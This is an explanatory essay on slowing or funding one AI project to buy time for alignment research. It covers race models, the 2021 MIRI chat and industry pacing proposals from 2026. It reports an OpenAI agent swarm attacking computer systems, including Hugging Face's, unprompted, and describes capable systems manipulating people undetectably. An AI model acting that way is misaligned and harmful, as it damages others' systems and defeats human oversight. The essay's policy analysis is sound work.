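# Slowing or funding a single AI project to buy time for alignment

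## What is the argument for slowing or funding one AI project?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers, including senior staff at those companies, worry that a company will build AGI before anyone has solved alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. An AGI with aims of its own could be very hard to stop, and the most pessimistic researchers think it would probably kill everyone.

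Slowing a single AI project, or moving money to it or away from it, is meant to give alignment researchers more time to work. It is a more modest idea than working harder on alignment or persuading every developer, or every government, to slow down at once. Hardly anyone puts it at the top of a list of things to do about AI, but the argument is that it might still be worth doing.

### Why build a system that nobody can align?

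Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than programming its goals directly. Nobody can reliably tell by inspecting the finished network what it will do in situations unlike its training.

Two safety leads at Anthropic publicly backed parts of the researcher Jacob Coxon's criticism when he resigned from the company in September 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better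 behavior".

Marks said developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon said his colleagues believed that no rival would take as much care as they would, so they had better get there first. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. So a frontier developer (a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of its day) need not be malicious or stupid to go ahead with a system it cannot align. Its leaders only have to believe that somebody else would do it worse, or that alignment will turn out easier than the pessimists think.

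"Buying time" here means postponing first arrival, the date when any project first builds a system capable enough to be catastrophic if misaligned. Delaying one project matters only to the extent that it postpones that date, and delaying a project that would have come in third may not postpone it at all. The phrase is now common inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks. *Pacing the Frontier* also says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, meaning without any commitment from its rivals.

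### The argument in premises

The argument goes like this:

1. Alignment is unsolved, and solving it will take longer than developers are on course to allow.
2. Developers will not all slow down together.
3. Someone can slow one project, or redirect its money or staff, at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore doing so can be worthwhile, even if something else ranks higher.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. Its last clause matters because people and money do not move freely between causes. An investor or a journalist who gives up on slowing an AI company does not then become an alignment researcher. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) similarly argues that most nontechnical people who worry about AI should press companies or governments for a slowdown within the next six to twelve months, while some technical people keep working on alignment in case superintelligence comes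 soon anyway.

Most of the difficulty is in premise 3. Staff, money, chips or customers may leave the slowed project for its rivals and speed them up, which is called substitution. Copying can have the opposite effect. If followers advance by using the leader's published results, leaked methods or model outputs, slowing the leader also slows them.

Premises 2 and 3 are also in some tension. The competition that keeps developers from slowing down together gives each of them a reason to fill any gap a rival leaves. A supporter of the argument has to believe that the other developers are too competitive to agree to a joint slowdown, yet unable to speed up enough to cancel the delay. Both can be true, since a company already working as fast as it can may be unable to go much faster. But whether both are true is a factual question, and the answer could differ from project to project.

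Refusing to fund an AI project may slow it, while funding a particular project may get work done that its competitors have little reason to do, such as research that stays unpublished.

### The 2021 discussion

Many of these points came up in an online chat in early September 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and a group of invited participants, nearly all anonymous. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped to found the field of AI alignment. MIRI published an edited transcript of the chat that November.

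A participant asked whether Yudkowsky's grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he argued, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop another group from building a lethal AGI three months to two years later. Nor could a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A participant replied that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity as a whole was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind, and that given any remotely plausible level of coordination, the remaining problem was technical.

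The two of them seem to have agreed on the facts. There would be no emergency if nobody built AGI, or if somebody could align one quickly. They differed over whether to treat the failure to coordinate or the failure to align AGI quickly as fixed. Someone who takes poor coordination as a given will put everything into alignment, while someone who thinks coordination could improve a little will look for partial measures.

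In another exchange, a participant summarized a threat model in which the nearest competitor is at most N years behind, where N is less than two, and building an aligned AGI takes longer than N years, even for a project that could already build an unaligned one. A competitor who does not care about safety therefore builds an unaligned AGI before the careful leader finishes. If G is the time between one project reaching a capability and the next project reaching it, and A is the extra time that alignment takes, the careful leader runs out of time whenever G is smaller than A. Slowing the follower increases G, while slowing the leader delays the first AGI but reduces G if the follower keeps moving.

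Yudkowsky illustrated the model with names from the AI field in 2021. DeepMind would build AGI first, and another developer would follow within about a year, unless China, France or someone else immediately stole the code. If that developer was Anthropic, it might also hold back. Within two years, though, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that stole copies from one another, and he could not see how the world would survive that. When a participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, he replied that plenty of people would build one because they thought it would be neat or profitable and did not expect it to destroy anything.

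Yudkowsky thought A would be long because training that works on a weak system may fail on a much more capable one. Developers can train the weak system to stop manipulating people in ways they can detect, but the stronger system could work out forms of manipulation that nobody notices. If a mistake kills the developers, they cannot correct the system afterwards. Others in the chat were less worried. One expected signs of trouble to appear early, in simpler systems, where attentive developers would catch them. Steve Omohundro, who let MIRI use his name, wanted developers to deploy only systems whose behaviour they had mathematically proved to stay within limits. Yudkowsky answered that the properties one can prove about giant arrays of numbers have nothing to do with whether the system is trying to hurt anyone. If the optimists were right, A would be short and a few extra months would matter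 much less.

A participant then asked how to rank solving alignment against "preventing or slowing down the next competitor". Yudkowsky said he did not know how to slow that competitor by more than a couple of years, even in plausible best cases, though he could see how someone might try. National security officials could tell their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. Developers could keep more of their research secret, since each publication shortened the time everyone had, and those who had an AGI could agree not to race. He was not sure any of this was possible, warned that attempts could backfire, and thought none of it would save anyone without progress on alignment. When someone suggested stirring up public fear, he asked what the delay would be for.

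He was not much more hopeful about funding. He said that more money for alignment did not obviously help, because it produced more low-quality work. But he did want a way to run sizeable machine learning projects, staffed by trustworthy people, whose results would stay private. A participant thought that finding five such people was feasible and that money could pay for the computing. This exchange is an early version of the case for funding one chosen project.

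Yet Yudkowsky saw some value in delay. After Andrew Critch, another researcher, reminded him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, he added a preface to the transcript saying that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. Even if less cooperative parties jumped in and the world ended a year later, he wrote, that was still better than its ending immediately. He closed with "Maybe the horse will sing," the punchline of an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. This is a thin reason for wanting a delay, but it supports the weak conclusion of the argument as long as the delay requires little sacrifice, though it doesn't establish how much sacrifice a year would justify.

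### Grace's case for slowing down

The research group AI Impacts discussed the idea at much greater length in December 2022. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed actively slowing it. They had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, she argued, yet considered it delusional to ask others to stop building a dangerous one. Her first guess about whether to slow AI was a strong "probably", though she did not claim to know that any particular slowdown was wise. She was most confident that technical work and slowing down should be held to the same standard of ambition.

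Grace counted several things as slowing AI. Overall progress might slow, for instance because funding declined. People and money might shift from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems to other work, including through moving investment between projects. Or researchers might halt a whole category of work until they were confident it was safe. Most of the concrete steps she listed do not require a global treaty. For example, someone could persuade a funder or chip manufacturer to stop helping, or a developer could publish less information that is useful to its rivals.

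She spent much of the essay replying to reasons for not trying to slow AI. She countered the feeling that technology is unstoppable with examples of valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases are good evidence that societies can slow a field, but weaker evidence about slowing one company while its rivals continue at full speed.

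Grace used a simple game with invented numbers to address the worry about losing an arms race. Two players hold ten units each and decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and in an arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In a "suicide race", both players lose all their units if either one builds. In the third version, there is a 50 percent chance of this destruction if either player builds, and otherwise the arms race rules apply.

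| Choice | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |
| One builds alone | builder +9, other −10 | builder −11, other −10 | builder −1, other −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Building is always the best move in the arms race and never in the suicide race. When the chance of destruction is 50 percent, the best move is to do whatever the other player does. With the same payoffs, building is worthwhile up to a 45 percent chance of destruction if the other player does not build, and up to 90 percent if they do. The specific thresholds are not important, but they illustrate Grace's point that a rival's decision to race does not settle whether one should race.

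Grace also tried a fuller model, again with made-up inputs, in which the players divide their effort between safety and capability. Even when the opponent puts everything into capability and unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the other player does best by working entirely on safety and losing the race. This is because she assumed that half of one player's safety work carries over to the other. The result could easily reverse against a rival who ignored everyone else's safety research.

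She answered other objections more briefly. One was that slowing AI would betray friends who work in the industry. She replied that many of those friends fear the same catastrophe, and that people outside the AI safety community could do the slowing. Another was that ignorant officials would write bad rules. She replied that bad rules are still effective at slowing things down.

Grace thought that even if huge efforts gained only a year or two, that could still be a lot. Safety and policy work would continue during that time, geopolitics and public opinion might change, and a public persuaded of the need for delay might allow more of it. She conceded that safety research may go better with more advanced AI to study, though she thought this could go either way. If research does go better that way, a developer that can delay for only a limited time should save the delay for later.

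Nearly all of this supports slowing AI in general. Her closest argument for slowing individual developers was a guess that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, and she said she did not have much evidence for it.

### From delay to a general halt

Yudkowsky, meanwhile, came to ask for much more than slowing or funding one project. Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In that announcement he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In another post that year he said that even restraint by all the powerful developers together would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely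 worldwide.

The 2022 exception then became the goal. In 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a worldwide shutdown, and in 2024 MIRI declared that it aimed to convince major powers to bring one about. By then it had shifted its priority from technical alignment research to policy and communications. This was part of a wider change in AI safety. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 most people in the field thought a global pause was unlikely, and that they became more hopeful after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI.

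MIRI's position is now stricter than the 2021 threat model. In September 2025, MIRI (2025) considered a world with a single AI project under tight international controls and a ban on all others. It concluded that the most likely outcome by far was still that everyone dies. With no competitors, the gap is as long as anyone could want, so on this view a longer gap is not enough. MIRI now calls for a globally enforced moratorium on superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". Gioino (2026) reports that in October 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even.

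The institute's governance researchers have drafted terms for such a moratorium in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judged that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Someone who shares MIRI's outlook could still favour slowing one project, but mainly to gain time to negotiate the halt.

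Alexander wants a fallback in case no halt ever comes, in which careful companies that are ahead would wait until the last possible moment, then use their lead to work on safety instead of further capability. He therefore opposes the demand that such a company stop now, whatever its rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could pause conditionally, stopping its capability research, moving the staff to alignment and products, and starting training again if nobody followed.

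## Why do AI developers not slow down together?

A company that pauses in the way Irving suggests will start training again if nobody follows. Whether anyone follows depends on what researchers, companies and governments gain by going fast, and on what they expect one another to do.

### Rewards for publishing

In the 2021 chat that MIRI published, Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. They publish anyway because their papers earn them status and higher salaries, while everyone shares the lost time.

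He arranged the ways of disclosing a discovery on a ladder:

1. a quiet internal result
2. a result that the company announces and demonstrates
3. a paper describing how to get the result
4. the code
5. the trained model

The more researchers disclose about a result, the more prestige they gain inside and outside the company, and the less time remains for alignment. Rivals learn from an announcement only that something is possible, but a released model saves them even the cost of training one.

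Yudkowsky thought it was futile to wish that everyone would act against their incentives. He wanted employers to change the incentives so that a researcher could keep a discovery private and still get pay, promotion and interesting projects. DeepMind, for example, could let small groups keep their results private even from the rest of the company. A company can do this without anyone else's agreement.

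He argued that secrecy has to start early to be of much use. If developers become secretive only in the last months, when everyone can see that a system will become AGI, nearly everything a rival needs is already public. The next group might then need only three more months. Ideas that 150 employees know will also leak, if only because some of them talk casually with outsiders. And even if the first three groups able to build AGI all held back, he expected the fourth to go ahead.

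Leading developers now keep some information private. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarks that AI companies rarely share data on how quickly their models get better at predicting text. But secrecy doesn't remove the reward for speed, because a company that publishes nothing still wins customers and investors by having a better model than its competitors.

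### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

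Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* represents how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, the most skilled team will usually win whatever precautions it takes, so skipping them gains a team little.

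Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- If it wins, its AI is more dangerous by *ε*. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the loss is *ε*/*n*.

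Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they all choose total safety. Extra teams make this worse because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from carelessness stays the same.

The table gives the chance of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The inputs are invented, with *μ* set at 2.

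| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

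More surprisingly, information is dangerous. When every team knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only Δ/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller), where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If it took more precautions, the second team would have an incentive to drop its own and overtake. A leader with a close rival therefore has to take few precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know how close their rivals are have less reason to cut precautions, although Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

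In this model, somebody always builds the AI, and the teams decide only how carefully to build it. We therefore can't use the model to find out whether they might all agree to wait.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this comparison may be too pessimistic. In a 2026 essay he suggested that the race could be more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too.

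His example has two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is only 10 percent, and the surviving world is better than one the rival leads but worse than one your country leads.

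If your rival will rush, you do better to rush too, because coming first means a lower risk of extinction and a better world if you survive. If your rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and leading the world may not be worth that.

To see the whole game, we can put invented values on the outcomes. Say that you value a world your country leads at 1, a world the rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of coming first. Your expected values are then:

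| Your choice | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.675 |

A country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does, as in Grace's game with a 50 percent chance of destruction. If the rival sees things the same way, there are two stable outcomes: both race or both slow down. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith therefore worries that people who say the other side will obviously defect may bring about the race they predict.

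But the game is a stag hunt only for some values. Suppose you think a world led by the rival is as bad as extinction, and so worth 0, while a shared world is worth 0.5. Waiting together is then worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 you get by rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This can also happen if waiting doesn't reduce the risk much. With the values in the table, rushing ahead of a patient rival is better than waiting if the risk after both wait is still above one third. Someone who doubts that alignment researchers would make good use of the time therefore has less reason to wait, even if they are very worried about extinction.

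Carlsmith also points out that some players may not believe in the danger. Unless they changed their minds, they would rush no matter what anyone else did, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown. But if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, waiting could be the best choice even against a rival that rushes.

### Newer models of the race

Other recent work reaches different conclusions depending on its assumptions about the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race. A country that counts only the advantage of being ahead, and treats its rival's speed as fixed, will overestimate what it gains by speeding up.

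*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it, so the danger counts equally against going first and going second and doesn't affect a country's choice between them. Only the fear of coming second does, so both sides race. In Carlsmith's example, the danger does affect the choice, because it falls to 10 percent if neither side rushes. The pessimistic result holds best for a country that is sure its rival will never wait.

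Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that can each race or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. Their model allows a catastrophe to cost more than victory is worth, and allows one state to be ahead of the other. They found four possible situations:

| Name | What the states do | When it arises |
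|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be so costly that racing is pointless |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader fears a catastrophe, while the follower fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, especially when they are almost level |

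States can sustain a pause more easily when the winner of the race would gain less at the loser's expense, and when they are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but they think that room is growing as more people fear losing control of AI.

Subversion is the most relevant situation for anyone who wants to slow a single project. A careful leader can be right to slow down by its own standards and still give a less careful follower a reason to speed up. The model has only two players, both states, so we can't use it to estimate how likely this is among half a dozen companies. It does show that persuading the leader that AI is dangerous isn't enough if the follower isn't persuaded too.

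### Acting alone and acting together

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer or country can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down because of an agreement or an outside authority such as a regulator.

A leading developer can restrain itself by using up its lead on safety work, or a developer can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out. The developer may think that the risk of continuing is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It may hope to relieve the pressure on others slightly, or want to act as it thinks everyone in its position should. It can also keep publishing safety research, and would have more resources to do so.

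The great advantage of individual restraint is that it requires no negotiation. It also avoids giving a single authority control over AI development, which Carlsmith regards as a serious danger of collective schemes. But a leading developer can slow down only until its rivals catch up, and when a company drops out, those that remain are still dangerous. Similarly, an investor can refuse to fund one project, or a regulator can delay it, without its rivals' agreement, but this doesn't stop the rivals.

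Collective restraint could keep rivals from overtaking a project that slows down. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about achieving it within one country, because governments already make companies follow common rules in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. He thinks it would be much harder internationally, because no world government can impose rules on countries, and he is wary of creating one. A badly designed agreement could also give authoritarian states an advantage, or let unused chips and ideas build up, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restraint ends.

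### The endorsements of September 2026

The heads of several frontier developers publicly supported collective restraint in September 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote early that month that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

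*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage within a year.

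His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step makes promises easier to check but doesn't slow development. The later steps would slow it, but other people have to agree to them. Anthropic had already explained why it didn't want to pause alone. According to a statement relayed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company thought a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

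Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors, but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The two responses are evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that wants to race whatever happens has little reason to ask for limits on everyone. But calling for a joint slowdown is easy, and a company may do it sincerely or because it expects none and wants to sound responsible.

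Karpf was suspicious because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leading company, so its rivals have reason to question whether the proposal is really about safety. Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

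Antitrust law is another obstacle. It exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and regulators could see a joint delay of better models as such an agreement.

Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Anthropic has urged regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they allow. Until governments provide that support, developers that agree to slow down together run a legal risk that a developer slowing down alone does not.

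On 29 September, the government brought six AI companies together to sign a voluntary accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but does not set a speed for AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

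### The China condition

According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

Bessent's remarks contain both beliefs that make racing look rational in Carlsmith's example. If China is certain to rush, the United States should rush too. And if a world in which China leads is about as bad as extinction, the United States should rush even if China would wait. Persuading Bessent that AI is dangerous would not change his conclusion unless it also changed one of those beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

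Amodei shares some of Bessent's concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A week later, he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

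Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in the best models does not automatically produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. If he is right, coming second is less terrible than Bessent thinks, and waiting is more attractive.

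Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If only American companies slowed down, they would therefore lose their lead before they had solved alignment. Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the two disagree partly about how hard alignment is.

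Yet Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from Bessent about what to do first. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. This makes sense in a stag hunt, where one player can persuade the other to cooperate by giving something up first. In a prisoner's dilemma the pause would not persuade China, though it would still delay the American projects.

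Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, had proposed a full version of such a deal in July. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and openly. A country that can't check whether its rival is complying will be tempted to assume the worst, so the think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would give later leaders the option of a deal.

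### Agreeing on a measure but not on a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have made more progress on the smaller problem of measuring how fast they are going. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

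Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's loss curve and saying he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss unless other rules made up for its drawbacks.

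A limit on pretraining loss would not cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The limit would encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed.

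Amodei has instead proposed a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve future models, and regulators could extend the wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day trial and delayed its next training run. OpenAI responded within hours with two safety principles of its own for the industry.

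The proposed limit on loss controls how capable a model can become before safety work catches up, while the proposed waiting period controls how soon that model can help build its successor. A company could obey either rule while breaking the other. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies still disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

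Sharing the data may even be risky. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that can see how close their rivals are take fewer precautions. But OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly agree on a limit, or notice a breach, without knowing how far along the other is. Sharing the data seems worth the risk if it leads to a limit, and less so if the companies keep racing.

### How many people would have to agree?

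In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Geoffrey Irving said that agreement among a surprisingly small number of people, probably fewer than ten, would be enough to slow AI down. They would be the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries, and potentially some people in China.

Irving's list is a useful correction to the idea that AI progress is an impersonal force, because ten people can meet in one room and each can know what the others have promised. But they are not free to do as they like. Company heads answer to investors, customers and courts, and presidents have rivals at home and abroad. With so few people, one refusal can also block an agreement, and Bessent's statement suggests that the American government was refusing in September. The list would grow if the technology spread to Yudkowsky's fourth or tenth group.

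Irving noticed before September that company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Their behaviour since then mostly fits that description. They have asked for common limits and government action, but have made only modest commitments to act alone. Slowing a single project requires persuading only one person on Irving's list, or that person's funders or regulators.

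## How much time does slowing one project buy?

Stopping one project for a year will usually delay the first advanced AI by much less than a year, because the other projects keep going. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the next project is and whether the stop slows it down or speeds it up.

### The next project sets the limit

In a hypothetical case with three projects and no intervention, A would build a dangerously capable system in month 24, B in month 27 and C in month 33. First arrival is the earliest of these dates, month 24. The table shows what happens if some of the projects are delayed by 12 months.

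| Projects delayed | A | B | C | First arrival | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | 33 | 24 | – |
| A | 36 | 27 | 33 | 27 | 3 months |
| B | 24 | 39 | 33 | 24 | 0 |
| A and B | 36 | 39 | 33 | 33 | 9 months |
| A, B and C | 36 | 39 | 45 | 36 | 12 months |

Delaying A gains only three months, because B then arrives first. Stopping A for another year would gain nothing more. Delaying the leader by *d* gains *d* or *G*, whichever is shorter, where *G* is again the gap to the next project.

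Delaying B gains no time on its own, but it adds six months if A is also delayed. Judging each slowdown separately would therefore underestimate their combined effect. Anyone delaying B can count on those six months only if someone else is going to delay A.

### When nobody knows who will be first

In reality nobody knows these dates. A simple way to include the uncertainty is to imagine *n* projects that each have the same constant yearly rate *r* of succeeding, independently of one another. At *r* = 0.1, each project has roughly a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any given year, however long it has already been trying. Stopping one project for *d* years then postpones first arrival by an average of

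[1 − exp(−(*n* − 1)*rd*)] × [1/((*n* − 1)*r*) − 1/(*nr*)] years.

This comes from two simpler facts:

- The stopped project would have been first with probability 1/*n*. If it would not have been first, stopping it gains nothing.
- If it would have been first, the gain is the length of the stop or the wait for the next project, whichever is shorter. That averages [1 − exp(−(*n* − 1)*rd*)]/((*n* − 1)*r*) years.

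Multiplying the two gives the formula. The table uses invented rates and gives the average gain in months.

| Number of projects | One-year stop, *r* = 0.1 | One-year stop, *r* = 0.5 | Permanent stop, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 60 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Stopping one of *n* equal projects for a short time *d* gains about *d*/*n*, so stopping one of five for a month gains about six days. If the projects are unequal, a short delay gains roughly its length multiplied by the chance that the delayed project would have been first.

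Slowing one project buys more time when there are few projects, because the slowed project is more likely to be the one that would have arrived first, and the next project is likely to be further behind. It also buys more time when the projects' arrival dates are widely spread, because more of the delay passes before another project arrives. With two projects, each with an arrival rate of 0.1 per year, stopping one for good would postpone the first arrival by five years on average.

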